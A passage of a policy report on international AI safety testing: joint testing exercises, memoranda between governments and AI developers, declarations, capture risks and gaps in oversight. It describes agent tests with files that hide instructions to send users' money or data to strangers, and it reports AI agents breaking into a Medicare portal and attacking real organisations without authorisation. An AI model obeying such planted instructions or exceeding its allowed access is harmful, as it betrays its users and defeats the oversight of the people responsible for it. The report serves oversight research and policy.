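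Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had given it worked examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, which may have exaggerated the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Tests of safeguards and agents

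The second joint test, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers checked whether safeguards held, and assessed the quality of the model's refusals and how reliably an evaluator could judge them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has separate analyses for nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers used a single AI model to mark answers. Drawing on that experience, they used two in the next exercise so that they could compare them.

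That third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools as well as answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The network published material on the exercise when members met in Vancouver in July 2025, and the full report followed in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail.

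The fraud and leakage part had 158 tasks, half on each risk, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. A third group contained accidental traps, so an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password.

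An agent that refused a harmless task failed it. Without this rule, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Two models acted as agents, a large closed one and a smaller one with open weights. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then judged it themselves, so that the testers could measure how often an automated judge disagreed with a human.

All the tools in this part were simulated, so no agent could send a real email or move real money. The testers gave up some realism to avoid accidents. A year later, agents attacked real organisations while Britain's AISI was testing their hacking abilities with open internet access.

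Small members contributed usefully to the exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, and institutes supplied fluent speakers of their own languages. An institute without a supercomputer or a classified laboratory can still detect when a model helps with a scam in Kiswahili that it would refuse in English. The exercise was mostly meant to find out what goes wrong in tests of agents. Seah and colleagues caution that the test results were not their main concern, because the science of such testing was too young.

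The United States is not among the participants listed for the second and third exercises, though it remained a member and hosted the San Diego meeting. Its absence may have limited what the network could do, because the American institute has the closest formal ties with the largest developers. None of the three exercises seems to have used an unreleased model.

The members have since drawn on their experience to publish a list of agreed practices, in February 2026, and to finish their first full guidance document, around the time of a meeting in Seoul later that year. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance document is for independent evaluators outside government. It explains how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper records.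 The three institutes had differed on most of these points in 2024.

Canada's institute also published an argument that evaluators should share as much as possible about their aims and methods, except for dangerous details such as test questions on biological weapons and the wording of successful jailbreaks. That exception is reasonable, but it covers some of the information a new institute would most like to receive from an older one. The members would need a more private arrangement to share it.

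### Agreements between pairs of institutes

Pairs of governments have made such arrangements, and Australia signed two in 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the full text of the one with Canada, dated 5 March, as *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). The two governments may exchange information on AI risks, tools and evaluations, do joint research, and send each other staff. They had to name contact officials within 30 days and agree on a workplan within 180. Neither government pays the other, and the memorandum is not legally binding.

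A developer might tell the Canadian institute in confidence that its next model can break into a common type of hospital software. The memorandum does not settle whether Canada could warn Australia. It allows the two countries to exchange information on risks, but only in line with each country's laws and policies, and it does not authorise them to share classified material. It has no clause on company secrets. Canada's promise of confidentiality to the developer would still apply, so Canadian officials would need the developer's consent unless their agreement with it already allowed them to tell other governments.

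A careful developer might hesitate to consent. Each government is "expected" to keep what it receives confidential, subject to its own laws. If a government intends to disclose something to a third party, it "will seek to" give the other government reasonable notice. Notice is weaker than a veto, and it would go to the Canadian government, which might not alert the company. Australia's freedom of information law adds some uncertainty, although it lets officials withhold confidential or commercially valuable material.

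The governments could solve most of this with a separate arrangement, which the memorandum allows. The arrangement could specify which kinds of warning an institute may pass on, who may read them, and how quickly the developer must answer a request for consent. Developers would have to accept similar terms in their agreements with each institute. Without such terms, officials would have to ask for permission during an emergency.

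Australia announced its agreement with Britain on 25 May 2026. The Australian Government lists three aims in its overview: sharing information and expertise on emerging capabilities, risks and testing methods; doing joint research; and supporting the international network. The overview does not mention developers' confidential information or joint access to models.

The British agreement could still be very useful to Australia's new institute, because much of what AISI knows belongs to AISI rather than to developers. AISI could probably share the design of its hardest simulated company network with Australian testers without asking any developer. It could also tell them which early results turned out to be misleading. But it can't give them access to the next Claude or GPT model unless the developer agrees.

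Agreements between governments can achieve more when the companies cooperate, as the joint British and American tests of unreleased models in 2024 showed. But both institutes already had working relations with the developers. A developer that has never worked with Australia's institute would have less reason to trust it, even though Britain does.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026 governments and frontier developers signed the same text. President Macron hosted the meeting in Paris. The approximately 50 participants, many of whom joined by video, included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

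The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments, ten companies and four research and civil society groups. The declaration stayed open, and the list soon changed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. The Japanese company Sakana AI, which was on the first list, is not on this one. The newer text also adds "verification" to the matters on which the signatories want quick results.

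The signatories made three groups of commitments, the first of which is about testing. Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and create a public collection of test methods and results. That would give the network's guidance a practical use, since an institute could compare its results with those of a developer or another government. The signatories did not set a date for any of this work.

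The second group concerns responsibility. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, though the text does not specify when or to whom. They also commit to having mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is the most valuable in the declaration because it applies to internal agents like the one that broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

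The developers promise less on access. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Britain already has arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so this wording changes little for it. If an official in Sierra Leone cited the declaration when asking OpenAI for access to a model, OpenAI could correctly answer that no arrangement between them provides for it.

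The third group is about warnings. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Both cyber incidents and cases in which a developer loses control of a model count. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief strategy officer had told Australian MPs that a partial report is better than a late one. The declaration would have been a good place to write that down with a deadline, but it has none, so a signatory could wait 29 days without clearly breaking it. Governments made a firmer promise of their own to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers at AI companies.

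The signatories created no body to check whether anyone keeps these promises. Scott (2026) notes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it is unclear how the promises will be enforced. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limit on risk. However, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. For a developer selling in Europe, those standards include the AI Act, which the Commission can enforce. In countries without such a law, the promise may require very little.

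The missing signatories weaken it further. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google has a closer published testing arrangement with Britain than most of the companies that signed, so it evidently doesn't object to government testing as such. Australia and Singapore, which both have memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft, are also missing from the list of nine.

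The absence of the United States probably matters most. The US government had stopped foreign governments from using Anthropic's models in June and had interrupted Britain's early access in September. Anthropic and OpenAI can promise in Paris to support independent evaluation, but the US government has not promised to let them.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Less than a month later, several of the same companies endorsed ten more general principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, developed them in confidential talks after King Charles invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The foundation published the principles on 4 December 2026, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace the same day.

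It is hard to disagree with the principles that AI should serve people and the environment and that its benefits and burdens "should be shared fairly". Others are closer to safety policy: prudence at the frontier is "common sense", AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), citing Politico, reports that each principle comes with practical implications. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about their health, education or treatment by the courts.

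It is unclear whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from those companies and Amazon only as "participants" who contributed to the work. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories. The foundation's own wording is safer to rely on. OpenAI's George Osborne said the company welcomed the principles, which commits it to less than a signature would.

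Without a list, nobody can be certain who did not take part. The foundation does not name Meta, but Meta could be among the "other major technology companies" it mentions. Google's participation is more notable because it had not signed the Paris Call. A set of values without reporting duties or a promise of outside evaluation was presumably easier to support.

Nobody checks whether companies follow the principles, and no government gets access to a model through them, so they are of little help to a safety institute that wants to test one. A campaigner may be able to embarrass a company by quoting them. The foundation did not intend them as a system of regulation. Hassabis counted this in their favour, telling reporters that the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred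 AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens.

### The G20, the United Nations and the US-China talks

Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a firmer agreement from the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in Manchester that November, based on the four principles he announced to MPs. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also promised that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

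Developers are involved in these preparations but would not be parties to the result. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis before announcing the plan and asked the companies to work with AISI on the standards. One of the principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. If G20 governments wrote that into their own laws, testers in many countries could gain a right to examine models, which a communiqué alone would not give them.

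The more immediate offer is Burnham's promise to open AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. A government without a testing team could use British methods and perhaps British testers. It would not necessarily get access to the models that AISI tests, for the same reason that Australia does not. The timetable is also slow, and Burnham has warned that waiting for the November summit would take too long, according to a Politico report cited by Thesis9.

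Agreement will be difficult to reach. G20 ministers issued a statement on national sovereignty in September 2026, and governments that put sovereignty first are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors in their companies' laboratories. President Trump had already made a similar point more bluntly when he told "globalist" organisations not to interfere with American models. Like other G20 texts, the ministers' statement was between governments, and it did not bind developers or entitle anyone to test a model.

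The United Nations has concentrated on shared knowledge. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members serve as individuals and assess existing research, so they work mainly from what developers and testers have already published. They have no right to examine unreleased models. Companies can join governments in the Dialogue. Its advantage over the network of ten is that countries with no safety institute can also be heard, though taking part does not give them test results.

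The United States and China have also held talks with each other on AI. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, so an agreement between them could do more to restrain the companies than any declaration signed in Paris. But these are talks between governments, and neither side appears to have offered the other, or anyone else, a model to test. If the two governments start warning each other of serious incidents, a third country will benefit only if one of them passes the warning on.

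## What the agreements share and what they add

An agreement with one developer can be more specific than a declaration, which makes the same general promise to every country that signs it. The table compares how specific the main agreements are. Britain and Australia published their texts in full. The entries for Japan, Singapore and South Korea rest on official summaries and press reports, so "not mentioned" in those entries is weaker evidence that the agreement omits a term.

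| Agreement | Legal force | Pre-release access | Incident notification | Publication of results | Commercial terms | If a party stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain–Anthropic, February 2025 | Not binding | Not mentioned; existing research continues | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Public services, start-ups, supply chains | Not mentioned |
| Britain–Cohere, June 2025 | Not binding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Public services, talent, defence | Not mentioned |
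| Britain–OpenAI, July 2025 | Not binding | Not mentioned; a technical information programme is possible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Public services, infrastructure | Not mentioned |
| Japan–Anthropic, October 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Britain–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Not binding | "Priority technical access", undefined | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; a separate research memorandum plans joint papers | Public services, schools, science; no advantage in competitions | Lapses after 36 months; no exit terms |
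| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | No legal effect | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Energy, data centres, start-ups, public service; no preference | Not mentioned |
| Australia–Microsoft, April 2026 | No legal effect | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI for public servants under an existing purchasing deal; no preference | Not mentioned |
| Singapore–OpenAI, May 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | More than S$300 million, a laboratory, training | Not mentioned |
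| Singapore–Microsoft, June 2026 | Not mentioned | A white paper on "trusted access" | Not mentioned | The white paper | None mentioned | Not mentioned |
| South Korea–Anthropic, June 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Exchange of information on cyber threats | Not mentioned | Claude for up to 60 academics | Not mentioned |
| Singapore–Anthropic, October 2026 | Not mentioned | No priority access | Exchanges on incident response, no duty to report | Not mentioned | Adoption by businesses and the public sector | Not mentioned |
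| EU AI Act | Binding law | Notice of large models; no routine testing before launch | Duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Summary of training data; no duty in Article 55 to publish test results | None | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; the Commission can have a model withdrawn |

The final column is nearly empty. Australia's model text for MOUs between governments provides for six months' notice, but none of the published agreements with developers provides for any. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, its memorandum did not require it to warn the government beforehand or give a reason. A clause requiring a few days' notice and an explanation would be a small burden on a developer, and officials would at least know they had a gap to fill.

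Singapore came closest to getting a term on incidents, but it seems to have wanted more. The day before Singapore signed with Anthropic, K. Shanmugam said that his government and several others had approached frontier companies for greater transparency and cooperation on future AI threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

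The British and Australian ministerial texts also don't specify who may publish a test result, or whether the developer may edit it first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry about trade secrets. AISI has published many findings that the companies are unlikely to have welcomed, so it presumably has workable terms elsewhere. A newer institute with only a ministerial memorandum would have to negotiate those terms itself, possibly after it had already found something embarrassing to the developer.

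### Safety clauses among economic aims

Most of these documents are mainly about growth. Both Australian memoranda and three of the four British ones have "AI opportunities" in their titles but not "safety". The fourth British one, with Google DeepMind, adds "security". The Australian Government's agreement with Anthropic has nine clauses that describe what the two sides will do. One covers work with safety institutions, another combines safety research with plans to expand in Australia, and the other seven are about the economy, infrastructure and public services.

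Governments want this balance at least as much as the companies do. In a briefing for a meeting with Dario Amodei, released by the Australian Government (2026), officials listed three aims under "what we want": to encourage Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia, in line with the national interest; to recognise the signing of the memorandum; and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. They did not list testing models as an aim. Officials also suggested telling Amodei about Australia's "vast sources of renewable energy, land and talent". The suggested messages included safety, between investment and research, as an area where the government wanted to turn intent into action.

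Industry departments normally pursue investment, but this one also signed the safety clause. Where safety institutes signed the agreements themselves, as in Japan's agreement with Anthropic and AISI's research memorandum with Google DeepMind, the published terms cover only research and testing methods. A government that wants more safety in its agreements could have the minister sign the data centre agreement and the safety institute negotiate a separate one.

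The signings have also tended to accompany new offices or sales efforts, as in Singapore. Koh reports Anthropic figures that rank Singapore second among 121 countries for use of Claude relative to population, at nearly six times what its size would predict. That level of use would give any software company a reason to open an office there, even if the country did not test models.

### OpenAI for Countries

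Agreements under OpenAI for Countries, the programme the company had offered to Australia, do not centre on a safety institute. OpenAI (2025) launched the programme on 7 May 2025, saying that many governments had asked for help building AI infrastructure like its Stargate data centres. The first partnership was in the United Arab Emirates. *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners, and describes the programme as helping governments build AI capability in coordination with the US government.

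Other deals in the programme have been closer to ordinary sales and training. According to OpenAI, Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis signed a memorandum that covers AI tools in secondary schools and help for start-ups, with the Onassis Foundation among the partners. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot. When Singapore announced its agreement with OpenAI that month, its Ministry of Digital Development and Information quoted OpenAI's chief revenue officer as the company's representative.

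Chile joined on 17 November 2026. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Chile will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork, train civil servants to use it safely, and offer start-ups advice and mentoring. A joint team will set the goals and write a first work plan later. OpenAI stated that the memorandum "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". This training is worthwhile, but it doesn't test whether the underlying model could attack a Chilean power company.

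The US government has an unusual role in this deal. OpenAI says the US Commerce Department supports the partnership through its American SI Exports Program, which Constantin describes as helping American AI companies win deals abroad. The Commerce Department also houses the American testing centre and issued the June export order. The department can therefore promote a model to Chile, test it for danger and cut off Chile's access to it, and Chile has a say only in the promotion.

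An agreement of this kind may still benefit the country that signs it. But it shows that a developer and a government can have a friendly, formal relationship, with a minister's signature on it, that has almost nothing to do with examining models. The number of such memoranda is therefore a poor measure of international oversight.

### What one-to-one agreements can add

The best argument for these agreements is that they do some things a treaty or declaration would do slowly or not at all. The evidence for this varies a lot.

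Agreements are faster to make than laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first use its powers over frontier models in August 2026, more than five years later. Australia signed with two developers before its safety institute had even opened. But signing quickly achieves little when the parties leave the content for later, as in Chile. Quick access to models matters more, and Britain is the best example. AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, while the EU's cybersecurity agency waited until September. This contrast is strong evidence that a working relationship can be faster than a new law, but much weaker evidence for the memoranda, since AISI's testing began before ministers signed any of them.

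Of the things the agreements add, hands-on access has the strongest evidence behind it. No declaration has given a tester access comparable to what AISI had to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. An arrangement among many countries would struggle to provide the same access, because ten institutes could not all meet the same engineers every week during a launch, and each institute that held an unprotected model would be another place from which someone could steal it. But all the good evidence comes from Britain and the United States. Singapore has a signed agreement but no priority access, so signing is evidently not enough to secure it.

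Working with developers should also build technical skill inside government. The UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind provides for exchanges on "indicators of accelerating AI progress", a subject outsiders can learn little about from published papers. Less than a year later, AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister that AI companies were using AI to speed up their own work. It is unclear how much of that knowledge came from the companies, and AISI's large budget probably explains its skill better than any memorandum does. The evidence that agreements build skill is moderate for Britain. An institute's expertise also helps only if the rest of the government consults it. In Australia, which had agreements with two developers, nobody told the safety institute about the Medicare breach for nine days.

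Test methods can be shared more widely than models because they are usually less secret. If AISI worked out a method with Google DeepMind, Britain could share it with Australia fairly quickly under the two countries' agreement. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic includes exchanges on testing standards, according to Constantin's *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (2026), and Singapore has led joint exercises in the international network. Sharing methods this way is plausible, but it has the weakest evidence of the four benefits. None of the network's exercises seems to have used a method that came out of a company-government agreement.

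### Whether commercial ties make a soft examiner

The main objection is that a government which courts a company's investment and buys its products will be lenient with it. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised this worry when Britain signed with OpenAI, warning that regulators who depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions. The article also noted that the memorandum bound neither side, so the government could still accept an offer from Anthropic.

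Governments do have commercial ties to these developers. British officials have used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations in minutes instead of weeks, according to the UK government. If ministers consult the public on regulating OpenAI, the company's own model could sort the replies. The UK government's memorandum with Cohere says cooperation on defence might include "informing the development of policy positions". That is an odd thing to put in a document about adopting the kind of product Cohere sells, though it may only mean explaining the technology to officials. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is investing in Anthropic and introducing its model, Claude, in the fund's own work.

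The UK government also cited investment when it announced its agreement with Google DeepMind, saying in the press release that its technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in a single month.

These ties could lead a tester to choose easier tasks, a director to hold back a report until after a launch, or a minister not to mention it. The testers are probably the least exposed to this pressure, because they don't negotiate data centre deals. Ministers are the most exposed, and they control the testers' budget.

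The clauses that deny the companies any preference are nearly identical in Australia's agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft, so the Australian government apparently has standard wording that it can reuse with other companies. Google DeepMind's memorandum adds that neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future purchasing.

The three earlier British texts are vaguer. Each states only that it does not prejudice future procurement decisions, or does not "prejudice against" them. This leaves the government free to buy from any company, but it doesn't clearly deny the signing company an advantage. Anthropic says the GOV.UK assistant project, which it helped build, built on the memorandum, and the purchasing clause was not designed to prevent that. Anthropic may well have been the best candidate for the work anyway.

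All these clauses are about favours in awarding money or permits. A minister could follow them all and still withhold a bad test result. Published findings are therefore better evidence of independence, and AISI has a good record, since it reported unauthorised attacks by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A captured institute would probably have described them in milder terms.

This record doesn't show what AISI found but did not publish. It is also evidence only about Britain. Without published results from the other partner governments, nobody can tell whether they would be lenient with developers.

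Safety institutes may face more pressure from their need for access than from money. An institute that wants to examine a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the last one, even if its government buys nothing from the developer and hopes for no investment. No-preference clauses do not address this problem. A legal right to examine models would reduce it, because the developer could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by withholding the next model.

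### Research on voluntary promises and corporate diplomacy

Research on older industries supports some of these worries. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme in which American chemical companies promised to improve their environmental and safety performance. The programme had no explicit sanctions at the time, and its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined.

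*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, a later study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), was more encouraging about promises that companies make under a regulator's supervision. It found that American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves if regulators monitored them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. If AI developers behave similarly, Australia's memoranda may work better once the country has its planned regulator, provided that companies don't sign them merely to avoid a fine.

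Evidence on AI companies is thinner. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over half. The scores were based on public disclosures, so a company that kept a promise without publicizing it could still have scored badly. An advantage of a safety agreement is that the partner government knows whether the developer delivered the model. The public usually doesn't, and the government may prefer not to disclose a failure to deliver.

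*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) is probably the most useful study of capture for this purpose. It describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

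AISI passes part of that test, because taxpayers fund it and it chooses its own tasks. But a developer can decide whether AISI gets access, which is uncomfortably close to letting a company choose its own auditor. Nobody rechecks most of AISI's results on unreleased models, although joint tests with the American institute in 2024 came close to this. Officials using the AI Act have an advantage on access because they don't need the developer's permission.

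Regulatory capture can also happen before testing begins. For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, 15 of whom raised agenda-setting as a way for companies to influence AI policy. The interviews are evidence of experts' concerns and don't prove that companies do this. But the memoranda fit the description fairly well, since they commit ministers and companies to a shared list of opportunities before turning to the risks.

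Scholars have also studied companies that act somewhat like states in foreign affairs. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. *Unpacking Cyber Norms* (Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato, 2018) examines Microsoft's efforts to promote international rules for behaviour in cyberspace. It treats the company as a "norm entrepreneur", someone who tries to persuade others to accept a new standard of conduct. Microsoft got governments and other companies to discuss its ideas, but its proposed "Digital Geneva Convention" has not become a treaty. This study of one company is decent evidence that a firm can put a subject on the diplomatic agenda, but very little evidence about whether governments then behave differently.

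AI developers have more to bargain with than Microsoft had, because governments badly want access to their models. But their home government can still overrule them, as it did with the June export order soon after Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

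## Unequal access and gaps in oversight

Most governments have no safety agreement with a frontier AI developer. The international network of testing institutes covers 35 countries, counting each EU member separately, which leaves out 158 of the United Nations' 193 members. Many of those 158 have no safety institute and too few paying customers to have much leverage over a developer.

Membership in the network doesn't give a government access to models either. Kenya is a member and wrote fraud tests for one of the joint exercises, but it seems to have no published safety agreement with a frontier developer.

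A country also needs somebody to receive a warning and act on it. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information up to 31 August to assess how ready 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of them, or seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The sample does not represent the whole world, but countries that publish little about AI policy are unlikely to be better prepared.

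### Who has agreements with whom

Five governments seem to have published safety terms with large American developers. In the table, "yes" means that the two sides have announced some cooperation on safety, however slight, which may not include early access to models.

| Government | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None published | None published |
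| Australia | Yes | None published | None published | Yes | None published | None published |
| Singapore | Yes | Investment and training only | Unclear | Yes | None published | None published |
| Japan | Yes | None published | None published | None published | None published | None published |
| South Korea | Yes | None published | None published | None published | None published | None published |

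Only ten of the 30 pairs have clear safety terms, and Anthropic accounts for half of them.

The xAI and Meta columns both lack a "yes", but these gaps matter for different reasons. xAI has a testing agreement with its home government and has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, so at least two authorities have some information about its work. Meta had no such agreement in June and had not signed the chapter. However, it has published the weights of many of its models, so any institute can test those without asking.

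### What Chinese developers have agreed

No Chinese developer seems to have published an agreement that lets a foreign government test its models before release. The nearest thing is Zhipu.ai's signature on the 2024 Seoul commitments. Zhipu's home government under those commitments is China's, so a British official who wanted the company's fuller safety information would have to negotiate for it without the years of working with engineers that AISI has had at other developers.

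The EU's AI Act is the main exception, because it also binds Chinese developers that supply models in Europe. But the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe, and a withdrawal order would not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

Chinese companies do discuss safety with foreigners. Qiao and colleagues wrote a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, as well as the British Standards Institution and the safety group SaferAI. Qiao and colleagues propose coordinated tests, joint verification of safety promises and shared incident reports. They state that the report does not represent any institution's position, so it does not commit contributors such as Baidu to these measures.

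When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, foreign testers can try to remove the safeguards themselves and run the model on their own computers for as long as they like, which they can't do with Claude or GPT. But attackers get access to the weights on the same day as the testers.

The United States may be able to keep a dangerous ability to itself for only a few months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and in July AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If those gaps hold, an ability that only selected American firms can use in spring may be free to download by the end of the year. A government that learns of the ability late has less time to prepare before then.

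### One hypothetical model and six governments

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an American developer finishes a model that can break into a common type of hospital network. The developer has signed the same texts as Anthropic and sells its products in Europe. It plans to give the model to trusted partners in early April and to sell a version with strong safeguards from 1 May. Australia has not yet passed its planned law. The table applies the rules and agreements as they stood in early December 2026.

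| Government | Who may test the model, and when | How the government hears of the danger | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | The federal testing centre and security agencies, for up to 30 days in March | From the developer, in early March | A voluntary agreement and the June executive order, with export controls in reserve |
| London | AISI, in March if the developer agrees and the White House doesn't object; otherwise perhaps not until May | From AISI's own tests, or from American intelligence | A memorandum that is not binding |
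| Canberra | The AI Safety Institute, probably in May, using the public version | From American or British intelligence, if they choose to pass it on | A memorandum that has no legal effect |
| Singapore | Its safety institute, probably in May; a government agency could apply for trusted access sooner | From the developer, when it considers sharing responsible | An MOU without priority access |
| Brussels | The AI Office, after 1 May, if the developer's documents are not enough | From the developer's risk report, at about the time of launch | The AI Act, which is binding |
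| A capital with no agreement | Anyone with a customer account, from 1 May | From the news, or the developer's published safety report | None |

The European Commission may be the first foreign authority to learn that the model exists, because the developer must notify it of a model this large while still building it. But the notice is about the model's size, and the developer may not yet know that the model will be good at attacking hospitals.

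The US government's role may also be larger than the published rules suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If officials stopped the hospital model in March, the other five governments might never hear of it, and so would have no reason to look for the same ability in the next Chinese release.

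The difference between Australia and Singapore comes mostly from Australia's membership in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, rather than from either country's agreement with the developer. Singapore is not a member. In June 2026 the alliance issued a joint public warning that AI-powered cyberattacks could turn into "crises" (Nichols, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*). Members also have private channels, which are probably more useful for urgent news than a memorandum with a company.

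Early testing by one government can still help other countries. Suppose AISI finds on 10 March that the model gets in through a flaw in the hospitals' login software. The maker can write a patch before May, and hospitals everywhere can install it, including those in the country with no agreement. This helps least where hospitals run old versions that the maker no longer patches. With a warning, their government could have disconnected the most exposed machines in April.

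### How governments learned of the cryptographic weaknesses

A real case followed much the same order. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so repairing one product will not remove them. Users have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that does not share the weaknesses and should also withstand quantum computers.

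The US government was the first to hear about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and the federal testing centre about it privately in the summer, and it stayed secret for months. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

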